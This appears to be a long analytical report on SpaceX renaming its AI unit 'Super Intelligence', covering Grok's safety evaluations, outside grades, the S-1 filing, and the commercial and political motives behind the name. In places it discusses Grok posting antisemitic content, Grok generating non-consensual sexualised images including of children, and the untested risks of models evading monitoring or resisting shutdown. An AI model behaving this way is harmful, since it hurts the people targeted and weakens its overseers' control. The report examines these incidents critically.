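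The August report has no section on loss of control, although xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) had one in April. The change may be partly in how the sections are labeled, since the August report still measures honesty and flattery, which the company considers relevant to control. But it gives no results from the sealed environments mentioned in the framework, and no test of whether Grok would evade monitoring or resist shutdown. Those tests would provide more evidence about Musk's main fear than anything in the table.

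Outsiders have checked some of SpaceXAI's safety work. The company gave evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without safeguards, and says they confirmed its own findings about the model's hacking ability. According to Tech Dev Notes' website log, *xAI Website* (2026), on 1 September SpaceXAI published an analysis by LatchBio, a biology software company, which found that Grok 4.6 led at detecting and refusing dangerous biology questions while remaining useful. Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that three weeks later the company said Grok 4.7 had set records on LatchBio's test and on HackerBench. The LatchBio result is better evidence because SpaceXAI wrote HackerBench itself.

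### Grades from outside experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of developers' safety work. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Musk's company fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F.

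| Developer | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Existential safety | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

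The drop in rank overstates xAI's decline, because the company had been only 0.19 points ahead of last place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). But its score also fell by 44%, from 1.17 to 0.65. xAI had returned the institute's survey for every earlier edition but not this one, which probably hurt its marks for openness.

The reviewers found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" or of continuing work on existential safety. They also criticized "gaping holes" in the company's testing, including a lack of data on its models' ability to do AI research, and said it had not tied its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

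Some of this is out of date because the evidence ended on 3 June. The framework issued later that month makes acceptable risk a condition of release, and the Grok 4.6 report measures AI research ability. Neither document shows that the company has a substantial safety team.

The grade is unlikely to reflect bias against Musk. He was an early donor to the institute, and one of the seven reviewers was Stuart Russell, Musk's expert witness against OpenAI. The institute does have views of its own, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed its statement against superintelligence.

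No company scored above D+ on existential safety, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) stressed that the leading companies had weakened their own commitments. Musk can reasonably say that no rival has solved the problem, but the three leading American laboratories are all well ahead of his company in this comparison, which weakens his case for joining the race.

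Microsoft reached a similar verdict on an older model, Grok 4, which it offers to its cloud customers. On the model's product page, *Grok 4*, Microsoft warns that its tests found the model "less aligned" than others it sells directly, with a higher risk of harmful content. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, but it also wants customers to buy access to Grok, so the warning deserves some weight.

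### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok's account on X praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic claims and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please", and he and his team launched Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July without mentioning the posts, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

xAI apologised on 12 July and gave a fuller explanation. An update had brought back old instructions that told Grok to be blunt, not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When users posted extremist messages, Grok copied them. The instructions were active for about 16 hours. xAI deleted posts, removed the instructions and said that the underlying language model was not at fault.

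A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts, which had insulted President Erdoğan. Poland's digital minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission.

### The sexualised images of winter 2025–26

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that they could reply to a photograph of a real person and have Grok publicly post a version showing them in a bikini or transparent clothing, without the person's consent. Many of the targets were women, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

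The cause was a feature that let anyone edit other people's pictures, with safeguards too weak to prevent an obvious misuse. xAI already knew about the general danger. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card*, issued in November 2025, describes filters to reject requests for child sexual abuse material, but they evidently did not stop the new feature from sexualising photographs of children.

On 9 January 2026 the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement addresses only part of the complaint, since an image can sexualise a child without nudity. On 22 January, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment*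 (2026), citing poor age checks and failed content moderation.

Regulators reacted much more strongly than they had in July. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general ordered the company to stop on 16 January, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. New Mexico sued Musk personally on 1 December 2026.

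The Grok 4.6 report gives a compliance rate of 0.00% on child sexual abuse material. But Grok 4.6 produces only text, so this result doesn't show whether the company has fixed its image generator.

### What the incidents have to do with superintelligence

These were failures of product safety. In both cases Grok more or less followed its instructions or its users' requests, rather than pursuing a goal of its own, and people at the company could stop it once they decided to. A company could make an inoffensive chatbot and still not know how to control a superintelligence. OpenAI and Google also face lawsuits over harm that their chatbots allegedly caused.

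The incidents are indirect evidence in two ways. First, Musk's company did not foresee how a few lines of instructions would affect its chatbot. Second, the curiosity and love of truth he wants to give a superintelligence would have to survive far greater changes than an update to a social media account.

In its December 2025 framework, xAI described Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage because the public could examine the model and the company could respond quickly. xAI updated the document on 30 December, while the sexualised images were spreading. It then took 10 days to limit the feature and 15 to announce a block on such edits. Developers often release software, watch for problems and then fix them, but Musk told US governors in 2017 that AI was too dangerous for this approach.

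### Lawsuits and the European code

Musk has called for public oversight of AI since 2014, but his company has done little to bring it about and has been more active in court. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found the company "largely silent on most policy questions" apart from Musk's personal support for California's safety bill in 2024.

On 29 December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their AI. The company argued that the law would expose trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

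The next month xAI sued Colorado over a law meant to stop AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. The company argued that the state was trying to impose its opinions on Grok, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

Neither law is about human extinction, so Musk can oppose both and still want a regulator for superintelligence. Laws like Colorado's could also be badly written, whatever one thinks of AI risk. xAI does not fight every state law. The day after suing California, it updated its framework and said it complied with SB 53, another California law, which covers catastrophic risks from frontier models.

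The California suit is harder to reconcile with Musk's old request for an agency that would first learn what AI companies were doing. A summary of training data is a mild form of disclosure, and SpaceXAI has published one in Europe, where EU law requires it. The company updated that document, *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), for Grok 4.6 on the day that model went on sale there. The two laws require somewhat different details, but it is difficult to see why California's summary would threaten the business if the European one is acceptable.

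The company's position on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fits Musk's warnings better. The voluntary code helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign only the safety chapter. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign. One would expect Musk's company to accept only the safety chapter if he cares mostly about catastrophe and has little patience for other regulation.

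The code has also changed how the company works. The company took the four dangers in its June 2026 framework from the code's safety chapter, and issued the framework about a month before the EU gained the power to enforce its rules for such models. Some of the improvement in 2026 probably came from competition and from customers who wanted safer products, but the timing suggests that regulation, which Musk spent years requesting, has made his company somewhat more careful.

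## What SpaceX stands to gain commercially from the name

The new name might help SpaceX sell more products. It might also appeal to investors, whom the company needs because it spends heavily on AI. But much of the AI unit's revenue now comes from renting computers to rivals, who have little reason to care what the unit is called.

### How much of SpaceX's business is AI

SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission ahead of a public share sale, is dated 20 May and was revised on 1 June in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In these filings, the AI unit consists of Grok, X and the data centres. It brought in $3.2 billion in 2025, or 17% of SpaceX's revenue, and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. It also accounted for $12.7 billion of capital spending on things like buildings and chips, which was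 61% of the company's total. That share rose to 76% in the first quarter of 2026.

The 17% figure overstates what SpaceX earned from AI because it includes advertising on X. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* put the share without that advertising at 6.7%.

SpaceX's hopes for AI were much bigger than its sales. It estimated its total addressable market, meaning the sales it could make if it won every possible customer, at $28.5 trillion. It attributed $26.5 trillion of that to AI, including $22.7 trillion to business applications. The whole US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so businesses seem unlikely to spend that much on AI unless it did much of the work they now pay people to do. SpaceX warned that the estimate might be wrong. Whatever the unit was called, anyone who bought the shares because of the estimate was already betting on something much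 closer to AGI than to the Grok of 2026.

SpaceX went public on 12 June, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). The flotation was the largest on record, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) noted. Since then AI has grown from a sixth of the company's revenue to more than half:

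| Period | AI revenue | Total revenue | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $18.7 billion | 17% |
| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion | $4.7 billion | 17% |
| April to June 2026 | $2.6 billion | $7.8 billion | 33% |
| July to September 2026 | $7.6 billion | $14.6 billion | 52% |

SpaceX published its third-quarter results on 20 October. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX made a net profit of $4.4 billion and an operating profit of $2.8 billion. At least $1.6 billion of the net profit therefore came from sources other than its operations, such as investment gains or tax benefits.

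Starlink and the rest of the connectivity business made $2.4 billion of the third-quarter operating profit, which leaves about $0.4 billion for rockets and AI together. The rocket business lost money in 2025 and again in early 2026. If it also lost money in the third quarter, the AI unit made an operating profit of more than $0.4 billion, after a loss of $1.26 billion in the second quarter.

SpaceX called the unit "Super Intelligence" in the same results, 16 days after Musk's posts. The accounts use this as a heading and don't use the name SpaceXSI. But the heading is better evidence than the job ads that the company is serious about the change, because a listed company has to be careful with its financial reports.

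The term "superintelligence" was new to SpaceX's investors. The company never used it, as one word or two, in the S-1's summary or its risk factors about the business. It called the unit AI, which it defined ambitiously as technology that enables machines to "comprehend reality", "exhibit creativity" and work with growing autonomy. That definition would exclude a spam filter. Since October, SpaceX has used "superintelligence", a more ambitious term, though its federal sense is modest.

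### Renting computers to rivals

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the use of about 325,000 chips at the Colossus sites, with lower fees for the first two months. Google made its own agreement with SpaceX in June. According to Popa (2026), in *Musk says Google wants to rent more computing power from SpaceX*, Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October 2026 to June 2029. That comes to about $30 billion. In late November, Musk wrote on X that Google was interested in renting more.

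These rentals explain a large part of the AI unit's growth. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that one customer, apparently Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter. At the full rate, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion in the third quarter, half of the AI unit's revenue and a quarter of the company's. Google's payments, which had not yet begun, will add almost $2.8 billion a quarter. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor also raised the unit's revenue.

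Google and Anthropic are paying SpaceX for chips and electricity to run their own models, and neither will pay more because SpaceX calls the business Super Intelligence. Morningstar argued that if Grok were SpaceX's real advantage, Anthropic would be the last company to rent the servers that train it. That slightly overstates the case, since SpaceX could have both a good model and some spare computers.

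The rentals also weaken Musk's claim to be a counterweight. He co-founded OpenAI to balance Google, and he now supplies Google with equipment for its AI business. He could defend the Anthropic deal on safety grounds, because Anthropic got the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, though it was only a C+. The deal also gives him a practical way to slow a frontier developer down, since either side can now end it with 90 days' notice. But ending it would cost SpaceX $15 billion a year unless it found another tenant, so he has a strong financial reason not to.

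### What SpaceX told investors about AI's dangers

An S-1 has to set out the main risks of buying the shares. SpaceX's risk factors cover a great many dangers, including drought, solar flares and attacks on its satellites by foreign governments. Those about AI are mostly about lawsuits, regulators and money:

- Grok may produce false, illegal or offensive material. SpaceX singled out the "Spicy" image mode and the "Unhinged" voice mode as especially risky.
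- Other people may use the company's AI for cyberattacks, fraud or activities that threaten people's safety.
- Governments may restrict AI if people come to see it as too disruptive.
- Customers may not find AI useful enough to justify its cost. SpaceX called the commercial value of frontier models "largely unproven".
- Models may stop improving as companies give them more data and computing power.

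None of these is about people losing control of AI, or about a catastrophe on the scale that Musk has described. SpaceX used the phrase "loss of control" in a warning about rockets returning through the atmosphere. It cited "existential threats" to humanity as a reason to settle other planets, so that people would not share the fate of the dinosaurs. The broadest danger from AI in the summary is that AI could use up the Earth's resources and cause instability, and SpaceX offered to help by putting data centres in orbit.

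Musk told the jury in Oakland that AI "could kill us all" 22 days before SpaceX filed the S-1. SpaceX warned investors that AI might not become powerful enough to pay for itself, but did not tell them about the worry Musk had described in court, that it might become too powerful. Both worries could be reasonable, since nobody knows how far AI will advance.

There are good reasons to leave extinction out of the risk factors. The risk is hardly specific to SpaceX shares, since extinction would also kill people who invested elsewhere. Lawyers also write risk factors largely with future lawsuits in mind, and there could be no lawsuits after extinction.

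That defence doesn't cover smaller disasters. If an AI escaped its developers' control and killed a few thousand people, governments might shut down data centres, and SpaceX's shares would fall much further than a brewery's. Companies also tend to list too many risks, because a warning in the S-1 helps protect them if shareholders sue later. The company clearly knew about this risk, since its safety frameworks of December 2025 and June 2026 both covered it.

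SpaceX warned investors that Musk's statements, "whether or not directly relating to us", could help or harm its business, its relations with regulators and its share price. It didn't mention what he had said about AI. A good example would have been his court testimony that AI, the company's fastest-growing line of work, might end the world.

The contrast is weak evidence about what Musk believes, because he had reasons to sound alarmed at the trial and confident when selling shares, and lawyers will have shaped much of the S-1. He still had legal reasons to be careful both times, since he testified under oath, and a chief executive has to sign an S-1 and can be sued over serious omissions.

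The S-1 may help to explain Musk's change of tone. SpaceX twice promised investors an "age of abundance", and in July Musk spoke of an "age of amazing abundance" when The Economist asked him about the risk. He had been publicly hopeful since at least 2024, before the share sale, but the sale gave him a new financial reason to emphasize that hope.

### What dotcom names did for share prices

Investors have sometimes paid a great deal for a fashionable name. The best-known study, *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001), examined 95 companies that changed to internet-related names, such as ones ending in ".com", between June 1998 and July 1999.

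The researchers ran an event study. They took the daily return on each company's shares around the announcement and subtracted a benchmark return for the same day. The difference is the abnormal return, the part that general market movements don't explain. They then averaged the abnormal returns across the companies and summed the daily averages.

Over the ten days around the announcement, shares of a typical company in the sample returned about 74 percentage points more than the benchmark. Companies that did little business on the internet gained about as much as real internet companies, and the researchers found no sign that the gains faded afterwards.

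The effect seems to depend on fashion. *Managerial Actions in Response to a Market Downturn*, a 2005 follow-up by Cooper, Rau and colleagues, found that after the dotcom crash investors rewarded companies for taking ".com" out of their names. In December 2017, when cryptocurrencies were booming, the small drinks company Long Island Iced Tea renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its shares more than doubled in a day.

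Many of the dotcom companies were small and obscure, so a new name could bring them to investors' attention. SpaceX was already well known, and its listed name and stock symbol, SPCX, stayed the same because Musk renamed only a unit within it. That unit already had "AI" in its name, so the change replaced one fashionable label with another that investors knew less well.

SpaceX's size makes a similar jump very unlikely. Its third-quarter profit was 35 cents a share, which implies about 12.6 billion shares. The day before the results, Musk said he planned to offer a share to "every kid in America", and Gerut estimated that this would cost $10.5 billion for 72 million children, or about $146 a share. At that price, SpaceX was worth roughly $1.8 trillion. A 74% rise would have added more than $1.3 trillion, about as much as the whole company was reportedly worth in February.

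The study found that companies gained equally whether or not they did much business online, which suggests that investors were responding more to the label than to any news about the business. Investors might respond to "Super Intelligence" in the same way, even though they already knew that SpaceX worked on AI. SpaceX also expected strong interest from small investors, who may pay more attention to names than professional fund managers do.

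Even a 1% rise in the share price would add about $18 billion to the company's value, more than its revenue for the quarter. Musk could not have sold shares to profit from such a rise, because an agreement bars him from selling his SpaceX shares until 2027. Other early shareholders could. Fortune (2026) reported in August that about 900 million more shares would become available for sale after the third-quarter results. A high share price also helps the company, which agreed to pay for Cursor in shares and will have to raise a lot more money. Analysts expect its annual capital spending to grow from about $70 billion in 2026 to almost $200 billion in 2028.

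### What one trading day can show

Musk announced the new name on a Sunday, so Monday 5 October was the first day investors could trade on the news. Any move in the share price that day would be very weak evidence of the name's commercial value.

SpaceX's share price moves a lot for reasons unrelated to its name. On 4 August the shares rose 9.4% to $125.33 while investors waited for the company's first quarterly results, then fell by more than 8% in after-hours trading once the results were out, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). The fall took the price to about $115, well below the $135 buyers paid in the flotation.

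Suppose the shares typically move 4% a day for reasons unrelated to the name. The name would then have to move them by about 8%, or almost $150 billion, before anyone could confidently tell its effect from ordinary daily movement. Cooper and his co-authors could have detected an effect of less than 1% because they averaged 95 companies that changed their names on different dates, which cuts the random noise by a factor of almost ten.

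Trump also announced his Super Intelligence Force that Sunday, and investors were still assessing the September order and the accord. A rise on Monday could have reflected hopes of federal business, though a fall could have been unrelated to federal policy.

Measuring over a longer period doesn't solve the problem. The price implied by Gerut's estimate is about 16% higher than the closing price on 4 August, but in those eleven weeks SpaceX was also turning its AI unit from a loss-maker into its biggest source of revenue. A researcher could do better by studying many companies that switched from "AI" to "SI", but so far too few have done so.

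### Recruits, customers and a crowded name

Several companies had used "superintelligence" in a name before Musk did. Ilya Sutskever, a researcher Musk once recruited from Google to OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang in 2025, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team later that year. All three used the word in roughly Bostrom's sense, for something they hoped to build, well before Trump applied the two-word version to existing software.

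Safe Superintelligence is the best evidence that the idea of superintelligence can attract money. Investors reportedly valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. Sutskever's reputation and plan probably attracted them much more than the name did, since an unknown founder could hardly have raised billions by using the same word. Sutskever also promised safety by putting "Safe" first in the name, which Musk didn't do.

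The name could help SpaceX most in recruitment. The company told investors that it had trouble hiring engineers, particularly for AI, and it competes for them with Meta and other companies that openly pursue superintelligence. The name might persuade some researchers that SpaceX is equally ambitious. But AI researchers are also the most likely to know that the federal label covers spam filters, and those who worry about superintelligence might prefer an employer with a better safety record.

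Ordinary customers will rarely see the name, because the chatbot is still called Grok and the social network is still called X. Those who do may not like it, since few people in the YouGov poll preferred the new term. SpaceX also can't keep the term to itself, because every AI company in the country can call its products Super Intelligence under the federal definition.

Musk's last big rename also suggests that he doesn't choose names mainly for commercial value. When he renamed Twitter to X in July 2023, Bloomberg reported that analysts and brand agencies estimated the change had lost between $4 billion and $20 billion of brand value. He has much less to lose this time, since few people had grown attached to "SpaceXAI" in the five months after he announced it. The federal government, which supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, is the customer most likely to care about the new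 name.

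## What Musk stands to gain politically from the name

The federal government buys rocket launches from SpaceX, licenses its satellites and can make rules for its AI. Trump runs that government and cares a lot about the term "Super Intelligence", so Musk had political reasons to adopt it. The leaders of six companies signed Trump's accord on 29 September, but only Musk then put the term into a company's name. Pressure from the president may explain why Musk started saying "SI", but not why he went much further than the others.

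### Musk and Trump since 2024

Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, soon after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. He spent about $290 million on that year's elections, mostly to help Trump and other Republicans. From January 2025 he was the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency, a new White House office for cutting federal spending and staff. On 30 May, as Musk was leaving that role, Trump gave him a ceremonial golden key in the Oval Office.

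Musk and Trump fell out within a week. Musk called Trump's main tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination". On 5 June Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions was to "terminate Elon's Governmental Subsidies and Contracts". Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. Tesla's shares fell 14% that day, cutting the company's value by about $150 billion. On 11 June Musk said that some of his posts about Trump had gone too far. But in July he announced a new political party.

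Little came of Musk's America Party, and he and Trump made up in stages. They shook hands at a memorial service on 21 September 2025, and Musk attended a White House dinner for the Saudi crown prince on 18 November.

The career of Jared Isaacman, a billionaire who has flown to space twice with SpaceX, followed the same course. Trump withdrew Isaacman's nomination to run NASA the day after giving Musk the golden key, and nominated him again that November. Trump gave other reasons for the withdrawal, so the timing proves little. Still, Musk had learned that his standing with Trump could affect his companies, and he had seen Tesla's shareholders lose a great deal of money in one afternoon.

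### The lunch of 29 September 2026

Musk had lunch at the White House with the leaders of five other technology companies on the day Trump signed the September order. Speaking beside Trump afterwards about jobs and health care, he said "AI", then corrected himself with "SI, pardon me" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Corrects Himself From AI to SI*, 2026). Lawler reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the same slip and promised, "I am going to get good at this."

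Musk's slip is the best single piece of evidence that he took up the term to please Trump. Five days before he agreed to put it in his company's name, he was still saying "AI" out of habit, and he apologised for it in front of Trump, who had asked for the change. The apology may only have been good manners, since people often use the word their host prefers. But in twelve years of talking about superintelligence, Musk had shown no wish to use the word for AI in general.

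The technology writer Siegler (2026), in *SIgh*, described Musk's "it's better" post as a public show of support for President Trump and noted that Trump gave Musk a medal shortly afterwards. The medal is poor evidence of a bargain, because Trump also honoured other technology leaders and officials had probably chosen the recipients before Musk posted.

### The accord and the rules Musk once wanted

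The accord came out of the same lunch but was a separate document from the order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), so the companies could sign it without agreeing to change how they talked. The signatories were Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Trump posted the two-page document, which includes a page for signatures, on Truth Social.

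Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of checks that companies should establish if they train or release frontier models:

1. Internal controls track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
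2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it has no legal force. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* found no mention of a penalty for breaking it. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

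According to Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026), the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and existing controls did not always work, as the break-in at Hugging Face had shown.

Musk's earlier demands were much stronger than the accord. The table compares it with the regulator he asked US governors to create in 2017 and the pause he endorsed in 2023.

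| | Regulator, 2017 | Pause, 2023 | The accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the companies | A public agency | Independent outside experts | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Effect on development | None until the agency understood AI well enough to write rules | No training beyond GPT-4's level for at least six months | None |
| If a company refuses | The agency could enforce its rules | Governments should impose a moratorium | Nothing specified |
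| What outsiders learn | The agency finds out what companies are doing | Anyone can verify the pause | Whatever a company chooses to publish |

One advantage of the accord over the 2023 letter is that the heads of leading companies signed it. If six companies keep even part of it, the accord could do more good than the letter, which every major laboratory ignored.

The outside audits also partly meet a request in the 2023 letter. A company can choose a lenient auditor, but an auditor with a reputation to protect may still find problems that staff missed or preferred not to report.

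Musk's company would have to do more than most other signatories to meet the second and fourth layers. In July the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team, so setting one up would be a substantial change. Its board committee would have to be independent of a chief executive who controls the company. SpaceX is not known to have announced that it has created the committee or appointed an outside auditor.

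Musk had already moved most of the way from supporting a public regulator to supporting self-regulation by July, when he proposed that rival companies test one another's models and that government step in only as a last resort. Signing the accord therefore didn't require him to abandon any position he still held. His plan was stricter than the accord in one respect, because a competitor has more reason than a hired auditor to find fault. It also included Chinese companies, while all six of the accord's signatories are American.

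The accord helps Musk more politically than the new term does, because it gives Trump an alternative to regulation. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The four layers include nothing like the slowdown Amodei had called for earlier that month. "We can win safely," Amodei said at the meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering this. If Congress required the outside audits and had the findings published, the accord would be much closer to what Musk wanted in 2017.

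### What SpaceX needs from Washington

The federal government supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or roughly $3.7 billion. SpaceX and its AI unit also need permission from several agencies:

- Military launches: in April 2025 the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 of 54 planned missions, worth an estimated $5.9 billion.
- NASA: SpaceX's contracts to carry astronauts to the space station are worth up to about $4.9 billion, and those for a Moon lander about $4 billion.
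- Grok: in July 2025 the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts with the same limit. That September the government's purchasing agency arranged for federal agencies to use Grok for 42 cents each over 18 months.
- Licences: the Federal Aviation Administration decides how often SpaceX can launch Starship, its largest rocket. In May 2025 it raised the limit at the company's Texas site from 5 launches a year to 25. The Federal Communications Commission decides on satellites, including the million that SpaceX wants for its orbital data centre.
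- Data centres: local officials issue many of the permits. The county health department in Memphis approved 15 gas turbines for Colossus in July 2025. But federal law sets the pollution rules, and that same month Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres.

The government also depends on SpaceX, so these figures make the company look more dependent on Trump than it is. After Musk and Trump fell out in June 2025, officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and reportedly concluded that they couldn't cancel most of them without harming the Pentagon or NASA. Musk's threat to retire Dragon was alarming because NASA had no other American spacecraft that could reliably take its astronauts to the space station.

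SpaceX also depends less on federal money than it used to. Its AI unit had grown so fast that federal sales, if they stayed at their 2025 level, made up only about 6% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. By then Anthropic was paying SpaceX far more than the federal government was.

Grok's position is much weaker than the rockets'. The government can easily replace it with another chatbot, and the 42-cent offer expires in March 2027, when Musk's company will presumably want to charge more. An AI supplier can also lose federal customers suddenly. In February 2026, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop certain limits on their military use, and Anthropic challenged the order in court.

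The name is most likely to help Musk where officials have a real choice, such as whether to buy Grok or which AI rules to enforce. It's much less likely to affect who gets a military launch contract that hardly any other company could carry out. Officials comparing chatbots should still care more about price and reliability than about whether a supplier has "SI" in its name. But their superiors answer to Trump, and a name that includes his favourite term is unlikely to annoy him.

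### How the other signatories responded

The actions of the other five signatories are the best test of political pressure, because they all attended the same lunch and all want something from Washington.

| Company | Use of the new label | Renamed anything after Trump's push? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Job ads, company accounts and Musk's posts | Yes, its AI unit |
| Nvidia | Huang called data centres "super intelligence factories" | No known change |
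| Meta | Zuckerberg says "superintelligence", as he did before Trump | No; Meta Superintelligence Labs dates from 2025 |
| Google | Signed the accord | No known change |
| OpenAI | Signed the accord | No known change |
| Anthropic | Signed the accord | No known change |

The companies had no explicit agreement to adopt the term, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*. Some of them planned to say "SI" when talking to Trump and the government, which seems to be enough to stay on good terms with him and takes almost no effort. Musk could have done the same without renaming his company.

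Huang was at first the keenest of the six. He used the term twice in one post and repeatedly in a discussion at the White House. By 17 November he was no longer chief executive, and Nvidia published its quarterly results that day under a website banner that still read "Artificial Intelligence Computing Leadership". The company has since ruled out his return to the job, according to Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026). A company name is more likely than a habit of speech to outlast the executive who adopted it.

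The comparison is limited because Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia have no "AI" in their company names, so they had nothing obvious to replace. Among the signatories, the only close parallel to SpaceXAI is OpenAI, which has one of the best-known names in the industry and would be foolish to give it up. Musk only had to change one letter of a name that few people used. The comparison shows that a company could keep Trump's goodwill without a rename, but not what the other executives would have done in Musk's position.

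Some people who didn't sign the accord embraced the term "SI" more than most who did. Siegler reported that Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, had renamed its AIforce product SIforce. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used "Super Intelligence" four times in a post of about 500 words and never wrote "AI". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told Fox News that he liked SI because "artificial" was "not a very flattering thing".

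Siegler thinks these executives have little choice, because offending Trump could hurt their companies and shareholders. He gives the example of Apple's Tim Cook, who declined to join a presidential trip abroad. Trump soon complained in public about "a little problem with Tim Cook", and Cook later gave him a golden gift in the Oval Office.

Cook's experience suggests that Trump notices small slights, but Siegler's account doesn't explain why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could carry on much as before. Fear of the president probably explains a few careful phrases at the White House better than it explains the names SpaceXSI and SIforce. Benioff and Musk seem to have seen an opportunity to stand out.

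### Trump's "enemy" post

On 8 October, four days after Musk announced the new name, Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "artificial intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" Musk can't have been responding to this post, although accounts of the rename sometimes mention it.

He might have expected something like it. According to Scribner (2026), in *Trump*, the State Department had told diplomats to use the term after Trump's speech to the United Nations on 22 September. A week later, the September order extended the rule to the whole executive branch. By the day of the rename, it was clear that Trump was serious about the term. Two days after the rename, on 6 October, the Justice Department told its staff to say "Super Intelligence", even in court filings "when appropriate", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone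 using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*.

But Trump didn't say what would happen to his new enemies, and the order contains no penalty. Scribner found that the White House was still using "AI" on its own website, AI.gov. But a chatbot on another government site, America.gov, told an Axios reporter that the executive branch uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" and "not the older term you used". No company is known to have lost a contract or a licence for saying "AI".

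The post makes it slightly harder for Musk to change his mind. If he went back to SpaceXAI while Trump was president, he would publicly return to a term that Trump had called the enemy's. He could have quietly dropped the idea in early October, as he has with other announcements, but doing so now would look like another quarrel with Trump.

### The Gulf of America comparison

One of Lawler's sources compared the label to Trump's renaming of the Gulf of Mexico as the Gulf of America, and Giella made the same comparison. Trump ordered that change on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Google and Apple changed their maps for American users about three weeks later. Many oil executives used the new name inside their companies as well as in public.

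The comparison supports the political explanation. Oil companies lease their drilling sites in the gulf from the federal government, so they had a reason to use the president's term even though no law required it.

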